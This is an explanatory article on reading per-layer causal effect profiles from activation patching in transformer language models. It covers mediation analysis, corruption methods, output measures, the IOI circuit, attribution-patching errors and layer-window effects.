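# Reading per-layer causal effect profiles in transformer models

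## Transformers, mediation analysis and the per-layer profile

A per-layer effect profile is a curve or heatmap that shows, for each layer of a neural network, how much the output changes when a researcher changes that layer's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers use these profiles in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, and mostly apply them to transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. To find where a model retrieves the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, for example, a researcher can intervene on one layer at a time, record how each intervention changes the answer, and plot the results against depth. The highest point of the plot sometimes marks where the retrieval happens, but not always. To tell whether it does, a reader needs to know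 how a transformer passes information from layer to layer and what kind of effect the plot measures.

### A grid of positions and layers

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It first converts the token at each place in the sequence, called a token position, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vector at every position. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) draws this computation as a grid with a row for each token position and a column for each layer. Each cell holds the vector for one position after one layer. The paper studies GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt fills 480 cells.

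From one column to the next, the model adds two things to each vector:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at some position after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention block, and m(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both blocks in detail. An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current position and all earlier ones, applies a linear map to the vectors at those positions, and adds their weighted sum to the vector at the current position. The MLP uses only the vector at its own position. It multiplies that vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Information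 therefore moves between positions only through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones.

Each block adds its output at a position to the vector already there, so h(l) is the running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all blocks so far at that position. Interpretability researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

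Because each block adds its output to the stream, a vector that the MLP in layer 5 adds to raise the logit of "Paris" is still present at every later layer, unless a later block cancels it. Changing "the activation at layer 20" can therefore mean changing the whole accumulated stream at that depth, or only what layer 20's own blocks add to it. The two experiments can give very different curves.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

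Statisticians and epidemiologists had a framework for effects that run through an intermediate variable well before anyone applied it to language models. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that treats a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Aspirin intake is a mediator, a variable on a route from the cause to the outcome. An ordinary trial measures the combined effect of the drug itself and the extra aspirin.

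To separate them, let x be 1 if a patient gets the drug and 0 if not. Let Z(x) be the amount of aspirin that this patient would take under x, and Y(x, z) the recovery that would follow from drug status x and aspirin intake z. Pearl's definitions for one patient are then:

```
total effect              TE  = Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))
natural direct effect     NDE = Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0))
natural indirect effect   NIE = Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))
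```

For a population, one averages each quantity over the patients. The direct effect is the change in outcome when a patient gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is the change when the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Pearl defined the indirect effect this way because one can't block the drug's own action by holding a variable constant, as one can block the route through aspirin by holding aspirin constant.

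If recovery is 3x + 2z, and the drug leads the patient to take one aspirin tablet instead of none, the total effect is 5, the direct effect 3 and the indirect effect 2. The direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect in linear models, but they may not in nonlinear ones. For example, suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and neither the drug nor the aspirin works without the other, so recovery is x times z. The total effect is 1, but the direct effect is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 0 and the indirect effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 0. Pearl's general rule is that the total effect equals the indirect effect of going from 0 to 1 minus the direct effect of going back from 1 to 0, which gives 0 − (−1) = 1 here. Transformers are not linear, so a small indirect effect through one layer does not prove that the layer played no part.

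Authors use different names for these effects. Pearl took his direct effect from Robins and Greenland, who called it "pure" in 1992, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows a later convention that calls Pearl's indirect effect "pure" and uses "natural" for Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(1, Z(0)), which also includes an interaction between the mediator and everything that bypasses it.

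Natural effects are hard to measure in human patients. Y(0, Z(1)) is the outcome for an untreated patient who takes as much aspirin as they would have taken if treated. Nobody can find out that amount without treating the patient, who then no longer counts as untreated. Researchers would have to test the same people twice from the same starting point. Much of Pearl's paper is therefore about the assumptions that allow an estimate from separate groups.

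A trained network removes this obstacle. A researcher can run it on one prompt, store any activation, then run it on a second prompt and substitute the stored value for the one the network would have computed. The researcher can test any number of interventions on the same input while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and can therefore compute Y(0, Z(1)) instead of inferring it. The result is harder to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream lets information bypass any component in a transformer on its way from earlier layers to later ones.

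### Gender bias in GPT-2

Before 2020, most work on the internals of language models relied on probing, according to Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. A few studies from 2018 on had begun to alter activations directly, but Mueller and colleagues credit the wider uptake of causal methods to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which treated parts of GPT-2 as mediators in Pearl's sense.

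Vig and colleagues' running example is the prompt "The nurse said that". The outcome is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which is 3.1% over 22.4%, or about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is about 13.1. They express effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For the indirect effect, they leave "nurse" in the prompt, set one part of the network to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", and measure how much the ratio changes.

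The experiments used two kinds of mediator, neurons and attention heads. The neuron experiments used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, and intervened at the position of the profession word. A "neuron" here is a single number in the hidden state of that word, though other authors reserve the term for the values inside an MLP. The attention experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as the rival continuations. They changed "she" to "he" in the input, and the intervention replaced the attention weights of a head.

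The attention effects peaked in the middle layers of the network. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, ten heads were enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144, and the first six heads that a greedy search picked were in layers 4 and 5. A randomly initialised copy of the model did not show this concentration, so the pattern came from training. The neuron effects were instead highest at the word embeddings (layer 0) and the first hidden layer, then fell steeply and rose again a little in the middle layers.

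The same family of models, studied with the same method on the same broad topic, produced one profile that peaks in the middle layers and another that peaks at the bottom. The experiments differed in mediator, sentences and token position, so the contrast can't be attributed to any one of these. The early peak for neurons is not very surprising, because at layer 0 the two prompts differ only in the vector for the profession word. Swapping that whole vector is equivalent to typing "man" instead of "nurse", so it must reproduce the total effect whatever the later layers compute. By the higher layers, attention has already carried information from the original word to other positions, and a swap at the profession word can't remove it.

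Vig and colleagues also saw vertical stripes in a heatmap of individual neurons, where neurons with the same index had similar effects in several successive layers. They tested two explanations, chance and residual connections carrying values between layers, and found chance less plausible in the higher layers. Summing separate effects was also an unreliable way to estimate a joint effect. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of all neurons summed to 4.0, while intervening on all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. For attention heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3% in any of the GPT-2 models.

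Vig and colleagues tried five models with other architectures, and none had quite the same neuron profile. In most, the effect declined gradually with depth, but in Transformer-XL it rose over the first third of the layers. They say they have no compelling theory of the differences. The concentration of attention effects was more consistent, at least in the two other models that predict text from left to right.

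### The heatmap of factual recall

Meng and colleagues produced the picture that most readers now associate with the method when they studied where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every activation. Then they ran each prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject ("The Space Needle"), which tends to stop the model from giving the right answer, "Seattle". In a third run they kept the noise but restored the clean vector at one token position and layer. The resulting gain in the probability of the right answer is the indirect effect for that position and layer. Repeating the procedure for every combination gives a map of positions against layers.

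Averaged over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Two regions of the map stood out, one in the last layers at the last token of the prompt and the other in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. The first was expected, because the model makes its prediction from the vector there. In the second, restoring the single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss.

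By then this kind of experiment had several names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as alternatives to activation patching. The terms are not always used interchangeably. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reserves "causal tracing" for the version with noise that Meng and colleagues introduced. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes to treat "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but notes that some authors also count ablations or arbitrary transformations of an activation as patching. All these procedures overwrite an activation and measure the effect on the output, but they differ in where the new value comes from.

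### What a peak can mean

The simplest profile is a line. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt. The plot shows the layer of the replacement on the horizontal axis and how far the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris" on the vertical axis. Adding an axis for token position or attention head turns the line into a heatmap, and each row of Meng and colleagues' heatmap is a curve over layers.

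Some profiles are a single spike and others a broad hump. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) contains an example of each. In its task, the model reads two entity-attribute pairs, then one of the entities again, and must give that entity's attribute. For the step that finds the right pair, the effect is in two heads in layer 0. For the step that fetches the attribute, the head effects spread over layers 2 to 6 and peak at layer 5.

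If a curve peaks clearly at layer 15, a reader may take the peak to mean that the information is present there, that layer 15 computed it, or that layer 15 is the place to edit the model. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The most modest of these claims is that the information is present, which is also the closest to what a patch tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats a score near 1, where the patch restores the full effect, as the mark of a sufficient mediator, meaning that inserting this activation is enough to restore the behaviour. This is more than a probe can establish, because the later layers must have used what the patch inserted. However, the result covers only what differs between the two runs, since *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) defines the effect in relation to the difference between the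 two inputs. For example, the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks, so a patch between those prompts doesn't show where the model represents that shared fact.

If the patch at layer 15 replaced the whole residual stream, it also replaced everything that layers 1 to 14 had written, so any of those layers may have computed the information instead of layer 15. In addition to their map of hidden states, Meng and colleagues drew separate maps for the outputs of the MLP and attention blocks, and ran an experiment in which they froze the MLPs in their corrupted state, before proposing that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

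The claim about editing goes further because it concerns weights rather than activations. Meng and colleagues proposed it as a hypothesis and tested it by rewriting a weight matrix in one mid-layer MLP so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Such an edit changes a matrix that the model applies to every later prompt, whereas a patch replaces a vector during one run on one prompt.

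## Computing the effect of one layer

A patching experiment needs two prompts that differ in the fact under study, an activation to replace, and a number that summarises the output. With the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record the output. This is the corrupted run.
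3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the stored one, and let the later layers compute from the new value. This is the patched run.
4. Subtract the output measure in the corrupted run from the output measure in the patched run.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 at every layer gives the profile. Everything before the patch is the same as in the corrupted run, so the difference in step 4 comes from the replacement alone. A curve over the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL at one token position takes 50 runs, and a map of all 480 cells for a ten-token prompt takes 482. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, or the fifth position in one won't correspond to the fifth position in the other.

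Meng and colleagues use the probability of the correct answer o as the output measure. Their definitions, with an asterisk for the corrupted run, are:

```
total effect      TE = P[o] − P*[o]
indirect effect   IE = P*, clean h(i,l)[o] − P*[o]
```

The first term in the second line is the probability of o when the subject is still corrupted but the vector h at position i and layer l has its clean value. In Pearl's notation, the whole line is Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0)), where the corrupted prompt corresponds to the untreated patient.

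Meng and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the subject, with a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) over a body of text. They repeat each prompt with ten draws of noise, and the noise lowers the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%. When they tried noise of only one standard deviation, the total effects became very small and the indirect effects were hard to tell apart.

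### Denoising and noising

The procedure above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. A researcher can also go the other way and put a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions denoising and noising. The second name has nothing to do with Gaussian noise, and both directions work with any kind of corrupted prompt. If M is the output measure, the two procedures are:

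| | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|
| Store activations from | the clean run | the corrupted run |
| Overwrite them in a run on | the corrupted prompt | the clean prompt |
| Effect | M(patched) − M(corrupted) | M(clean) − M(patched) |
| A large effect means that | the patch restores the behaviour | the patch breaks the behaviour |

The two effects can differ at the same layer because the rest of the model is in its corrupted state in one case and its clean state in the other.

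A researcher without a second prompt can overwrite an activation with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer a second prompt. Zeroing an activation removes all the information it carries, including that the sentence is in English, whereas a well-chosen second prompt changes one thing at a time. For example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the part of the model that processes the landmark. To find the part that determines which attribute the model recalls, one can use the Colosseum in both prompts but change the ending from "in the city of" to "in the country of".

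### One patch on several measures

The probability of the right answer is only one possible output measure. Another is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Researchers often divide an effect by the total effect, which gives the recovery:

```
recovery = (M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted))
```

Recovery is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the clean output. It is negative if the patch makes the answer worse, and it can exceed 1.

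The table below works through the Eiffel Tower example with invented numbers. It assumes that all tokens other than "Paris" and "Rome" together add as much to the softmax denominator as one token with a logit of 13, and that the patches don't change this.

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Probability of "Paris" | Logit difference | Recovery (probability) | Recovery (logit difference) |
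|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 | 10 | 95.0% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 16 | 0.2% | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch at layer 8 | 13 | 16 | 4.5% | −3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Patch at layer 15 | 13 | 13 | 33.3% | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Patch at layer 20 | 10 | 13 | 2.4% | −3 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The patch at layer 8 restores a quarter of the clean behaviour when measured by logit difference, but only about a twentieth when measured by probability, which a reader could easily mistake for background noise. The patch at layer 15 has twice the effect of the layer 8 patch in logit difference and almost eight times the effect in probability. The same patches on the same model would therefore produce a broad hump in a plot of logit difference and a sharp spike in a plot of probability.

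This happens because adding δ to a token's logit multiplies its odds, p/(1 − p), by e^δ. An increase of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, 27% to 73%, and 99% to 99.9%. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the more natural unit because each block adds a vector to the residual stream and the logit difference is a roughly linear function of that stream. A block can easily add 1 to the logit difference whatever the other blocks do, but it can't easily add 20 percentage points to a probability.

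The logit difference can also mislead, as the last row of the table shows. The patch at layer 20 leaves the logit of "Paris" unchanged and only lowers that of "Rome", yet it scores as well as the patch at layer 8. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can produce false positives. The corrupted model usually puts a high probability on the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model tends to lower that answer's logit and raise the logit difference. They recommend also checking the logits of the individual answers.

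They also compare several measures on one real patching experiment, using GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the correct answer among all tokens jumps around layer 15, where the answer's logit overtakes those of the last few competing tokens, but hardly responds to other changes in the logits. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produces a jump in probability. After that, the logarithm of the probability levels off because "Paris" is already the model's top guess. A reader who saw only one of these curves might conclude that layer 15 or layer 17 was decisive, when the difference comes from the choice of measure.

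Dividing by a small baseline distorts a profile even more. In a study of arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues used a measure that includes the gain in probability divided by the probability in the corrupted run. With the numbers in the table, this ratio would be about 18 for layer 8 and 141 for layer 15. In their 2023 paper *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very pronounced peak from that study and traced it to the small denominator.

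### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence about these choices comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". John is the subject and appears twice, and Mary is the indirect object. The natural output measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Components that raise the logits of all names equally do not change this difference, which is useful because they do not help the model choose between the two names.

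The task is popular partly because researchers know a lot about how GPT-2 small solves it. Wang and colleagues had traced the behaviour to a set of attention heads before Zhang and Nanda ran their comparison. Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before. Name mover heads work at the last token, where they attend to a name and copy it to the output. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) largely determine where the name movers attend. Two negative name movers counteract the name movers and lower the score. The circuit also contains induction heads, which detect repeated text. Researchers write heads as layer and number, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

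In this task, the choice of corrupted prompt also affects what the patches trace. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer changes from Mary, the second name in the sentence, to John, the first. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patches between these prompts trace both the value and the position of the indirect object. If "John" and "Mary" trade places throughout, the right answer also changes to John, but it is still the second name, so patches trace only the value. Replacing every name with an unrelated one means the patches can pick up every component that matters for the task.

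### Noise against a matched prompt

Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noise with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones of the same length. They tested both on factual recall in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of". Each prompt in a pair served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. The patches restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, mostly in groups of five adjacent layers.

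With noise, the curve had a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had found. The peak hardly stood out with token replacement, whether Zhang and Nanda measured probability or logit difference. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. This weakens the case for a sharply localised site of factual recall, although Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results from noise are illusory.

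Noise doesn't always produce the sharper curve. Zhang and Nanda also gave the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J short arithmetic problems with two worked examples. For addition and subtraction, token replacement gave an MLP profile up to four times as concentrated as noise did, and for multiplication the two methods nearly matched. A simple rule, such as discounting any peak that comes from noise, therefore can't correct for the choice of corruption.

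On the IOI task, they corrupted the second mention of the subject in 500 prompts and patched the attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. These are the heads they detected:

| Corruption | Measure | Heads with positive effects | Heads with negative effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
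| Token replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Most of the core is stable, but the differences matter when reading the results by layer. All combinations in the table should be measuring the same circuit, yet with noise and probability, layer 9 drops out entirely, even though it contains head 9.9, one of the circuit's three name movers. The same combination marks head 0.10 as harmful, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise, which this head reads almost directly, pushes the model outside its normal range.

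None of the four combinations found the other two name movers, 9.6 and 10.0. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the first mention of the subject and the indirect object, they detected all three name movers with almost every combination, but no S-inhibition heads. They used the same prompts and model, and changed only which names they corrupted. A low value at a layer can therefore mean that the two runs don't differ in the information that the layer handles.

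Zhang and Nanda found further disagreement between corruptions and measures on two smaller tasks. In one, GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45. Only two heads, 7.10 and 9.1, showed a positive effect under both corruptions and all three measures. The third measure was the KL divergence between the model's whole output distribution and that of the clean run. In the other task, a four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function. The results with noise were rather messy, but heads 3.0 and 3.6 appeared at the last token in every variant. In both tasks, a component that appears across corruptions and measures deserves more trust than one that appears in a single plot.

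### Where probability and logit difference disagree

In the table of IOI heads, token replacement detects head 11.10 when the measure is logit difference but not when it is probability. Zhang and Nanda explain that the average probability of the original indirect object in the corrupted run is only 0.03, and a probability can't fall below zero, so no patch can have an average effect below −0.03. The mean effect over all heads is 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which puts the threshold for detection at −0.027. A head would have to remove nearly all of the remaining probability to reach that threshold, and 11.10 scores −0.022. With noise, the corrupted run leaves a probability of 0.13, so harmful heads can have larger negative effects.

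To check this, they replaced all the names with random ones, which cut the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. They could then no longer detect either negative name mover by probability, but they still could by logit difference. More generally, if the corruption is strong, effects measured by probability can't fall far below zero, so a profile without negative layers doesn't show that none exist.

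The choice of measure also changed which token stood out in factual recall. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token and divided by the sum at the middle subject tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 for probability but 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference. A ratio of 0.77 means that the middle subject tokens had a larger summed effect than the last one, whereas Meng and colleagues' account gives the last subject token a special role. The comparison makes that role look partly like a product of the measure, but it doesn't refute the account, because the ratio sums over all layers and the account concerns the middle layers.

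Zhang and Nanda recommend using token replacement and logit difference by default, and falling back on noise if no matched prompt of equal length exists. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust logit difference most when measures disagree. They add that computing several measures takes almost no extra compute once the patched run is done, so there is little reason to plot only one.

### Attribution patching

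Exact patching needs a separate run for every activation. That is affordable for 48 layers, but not for every neuron at every position in a large model. Researchers then often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes a gradient, which states how much the output measure would change per unit of a very small change in each number inside the model. Let a be the activation in question and f the output measure on the corrupted prompt. The estimate is:

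```
effect ≈ ∇f(a_corrupted) · (a_clean − a_corrupted)
```

The estimate multiplies the slope at the corrupted activation by the distance to the clean one. It would be exact if f were linear in a, but in a transformer it can be far off. Suppose the output depends on a number s through the function 1/(1 + e^−s), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, much as an attention weight does when one score changes and the others stay fixed. If the patch moves s from −6 to 6, the true effect is 0.995. But the curve is almost flat at −6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the estimate is 0.0025 × 12, or 0.03, which makes an important component look negligible. If the patch moves s from 0 to 6, the slope at the starting point is 0.25, so the estimate is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which exaggerates the true effect of 0.50.

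*AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which attribution patching misses components that matter. The first is when attention is in the flat part of its curve, as in the example. The paper's fix is to recompute the softmax exactly when patching the queries and keys (the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights), and to use the gradient only for the steps after the softmax. The second is when a component has large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel, so that a small error in either can hide it. For this, the paper uses dropout on the backward pass, which randomly removes parts of the gradient so that the effects cancel less. Even without these changes, attribution patching did better than all the other approximations in the paper's comparison.

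Attribution patching works particularly badly on the residual stream, and many researchers suspected that layer normalisation was the cause. Before each block, GPT-2 subtracts the mean from the residual vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. Making the centred vector 10% longer therefore has almost no effect on what the block receives. If a patch points in roughly the same direction as the stream, the gradient through the normalisation is close to zero, and the estimate misses much of the effect. Patches that replace the whole stream seem especially prone to this error.

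Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion directly in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They took trained GPT-2 models and replaced the division by each vector's own standard deviation with division by a fixed average, one normalisation layer at a time, fine-tuning the model after each step. This made every normalisation layer linear and slightly reduced accuracy. They then compared attribution patching with exact patching in three versions of GPT-2 small: the original, the version without normalisation, and a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation. They patched the residual stream before each block on 480 IOI prompts and measured the effect by normalised logit difference.

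Removing normalisation did not improve the estimates. For each layer, Baroni and colleagues added up the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the total for the model without normalisation from the total for the control. A positive difference would mean that removing normalisation had helped. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, which is indistinguishable from no change. They conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities in the transformer.

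Removing normalisation clearly worked, because it fixed a different approximation, direct logit attribution. This method estimates a head's contribution to the logits, excluding effects through later blocks, and treats the final normalisation as a fixed scale. Its average error fell from 49% of the true effect in the original model to zero in the model without normalisation. But this result covers only one task in a small model, and fine-tuning may have changed how the model does that task.

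Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer an explanation that fits this result. They expand the output measure around the starting activation. With δ for the change in the activation, the error of attribution patching is:

```
error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder
```

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the activation moves. Earlier corrections used only the curvature of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network from that point to the output was between 2 and 66 times as large, and almost uncorrelated with the component's own curvature (r = 0.04). Correcting with the component's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The error depends mostly on how later layers respond to the patch, so one can't predict it by inspecting the patched layer.

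Zhang and Wang call the size of the quadratic term relative to the estimate the reliability score, and consider an estimate trustworthy if the score is far below 1. In the S-curve example, the move from −6 to 6 gets a score of about 6, so the method would flag it. Adding the quadratic term raises the estimate from 0.03 to about 0.21, still far below the true change of 0.995, because the curve changes too much along the way. Splitting the move into four steps and applying the correction at each gives 1.04. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version with five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. A single correction takes about three times as much computation as one backward pass.

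Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove these errors either. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a test on GPT-2, and that the same components were wrong in the same direction on new prompts. A smooth average curve from attribution patching can therefore be consistently wrong at particular layers.

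Zhang and colleagues used this regularity to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, they patched a small sample of components exactly, took the median error, and shifted the estimates for all the other components by that amount. They used the remaining computation to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. This lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same amount of computation on exact patches alone. For averages over many prompts, they learned a separate correction for each component from a few exactly patched prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79%.

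A curve with one point per layer needs few of these corrections. A model with 48 layers needs only 48 patched runs per prompt, and exact patching takes the least compute in the residual stream, where attribution patching does badly. Attribution patching is more useful for searching through thousands of heads or neurons, as long as the researcher then patches the promising ones exactly.

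## From single effects to a plotted curve

Patching every position and layer of GPT-2 XL on 1,000 ten-token prompts gives 480,000 effects, but a curve over the model's layers has only 48 points. To reduce the effects to a curve, researchers have to choose or combine token positions and average over prompts. Many also patch several neighbouring layers at once, so each point on the curve covers more than one layer.

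If e(p, t, l) is the effect on prompt p of a patch at position t and layer l, two common curves are:

```
one chosen position:      curve(l) = mean over p of e(p, t*, l)
maximum over positions:   curve(l) = mean over p of [ max over t of e(p, t, l) ]
```

Here t* is a position with the same role in every prompt, such as the last token of the subject. All of these choices can move, widen or flatten a peak without any change in the model.

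### Token positions

The table gives invented recoveries for one prompt at two positions and four layers.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 | Layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the subject | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Maximum of the two | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The curve for the subject peaks at layer 15, and the curve for the last token keeps rising. The maximum across positions follows the subject curve at first and the last-token curve later, with a dip at layer 25 in between. At the dip, information is moving from the subject to the last token and neither position holds all of it, so the lower value does not mean that layer 25 matters less.

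A curve for a single position is easier to read, as long as the position suits the question. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how identity cues in a prompt affect a model, patches only the last token. The paper argues that the model generates its first output token there, that attention has already mixed in information from the whole prompt, and that this choice avoids mismatched positions when two prompts differ in length. In the first few layers, however, attention may not have carried the cue to the last token yet, so a low value there doesn't show that those layers don't use it.

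The same layer can show no effect at one position and a large effect at another. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanges activations between a base model and a fine-tuned version of it while they process summaries of textbooks. From layer 14 on, exchanging activations at the positions of the text had no effect in either direction. But at layers 14 to 20, inserting the base model's activations at the positions after the text fully restored the base model's behaviour in the fine-tuned model. The curve for the text positions therefore drops to zero at about the depth where the curve for the later positions peaks.

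A position that works for most prompts can fail for some. In factual recall, Meng and colleagues found that the decisive word in "Mitsubishi Electric" is "Mitsubishi", and in "Windows Media Player" it is "Windows". The effect at the last subject token can then be weak or even negative. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, avoid this problem by taking the largest effect over all tokens at each layer. The resulting curve no longer shows which token was decisive, and it is biased upward. If the effects at ten irrelevant positions scatter randomly around zero, the largest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above zero.

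Some researchers instead patch several positions together. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical vision-language models, replaced activations in token windows of different widths around the answer. Eight-token windows gave the most consistent layer curves. Larger windows sometimes gave smoother curves, but the paper attributes this mainly to patching too much rather than to better localisation. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence of accurate localisation.

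### Restoration windows

When Meng and colleagues mapped MLP and attention outputs separately, they found that restoring a single output had "generally negligible effects". They took this as a sign that the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten outputs at once. The value plotted at layer l comes from restoring the outputs of layers l−4 to l+5. With these windows, the MLP effect at the last subject token peaks at layer 17, at 6.6 percentage points.

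Suppose only the MLP in layer 16 matters, and restoring it brings back the whole answer. The window plotted at layer 11 covers layers 7 to 16, and the one plotted at layer 20 covers layers 16 to 25. These two windows and all those between them contain layer 16, so the curve is at 1 from layer 11 to layer 20 and at 0 elsewhere. The single layer therefore appears as a plateau ten layers wide, centered at 15.5 rather than 16 because each window reaches one layer further up than down.

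Now suppose that the model needs layers 14, 16 and 18 together, and that restoring only one or two of them does nothing. The curve then depends on the size of the window:

| Layers restored together | Curve |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 everywhere |
| 3 (l−1 to l+1) | 0 everywhere |
| 5 (l−2 to l+2) | 1 at layer 16 only |
| 10 (l−4 to l+5) | 1 at layers 13 to 18 |

With a window of five, the curve has a sharp spike at layer 16, although layer 16 is no more important than layers 14 and 18. With a window of ten, the plateau includes layers 13, 15 and 17, which do nothing, and is narrower than the plateau for a single decisive layer. In general, if the necessary layers span s layers and the window covers w, the plateau is w − s + 1 points wide. A narrower plateau can therefore mean that the computation is more spread out.

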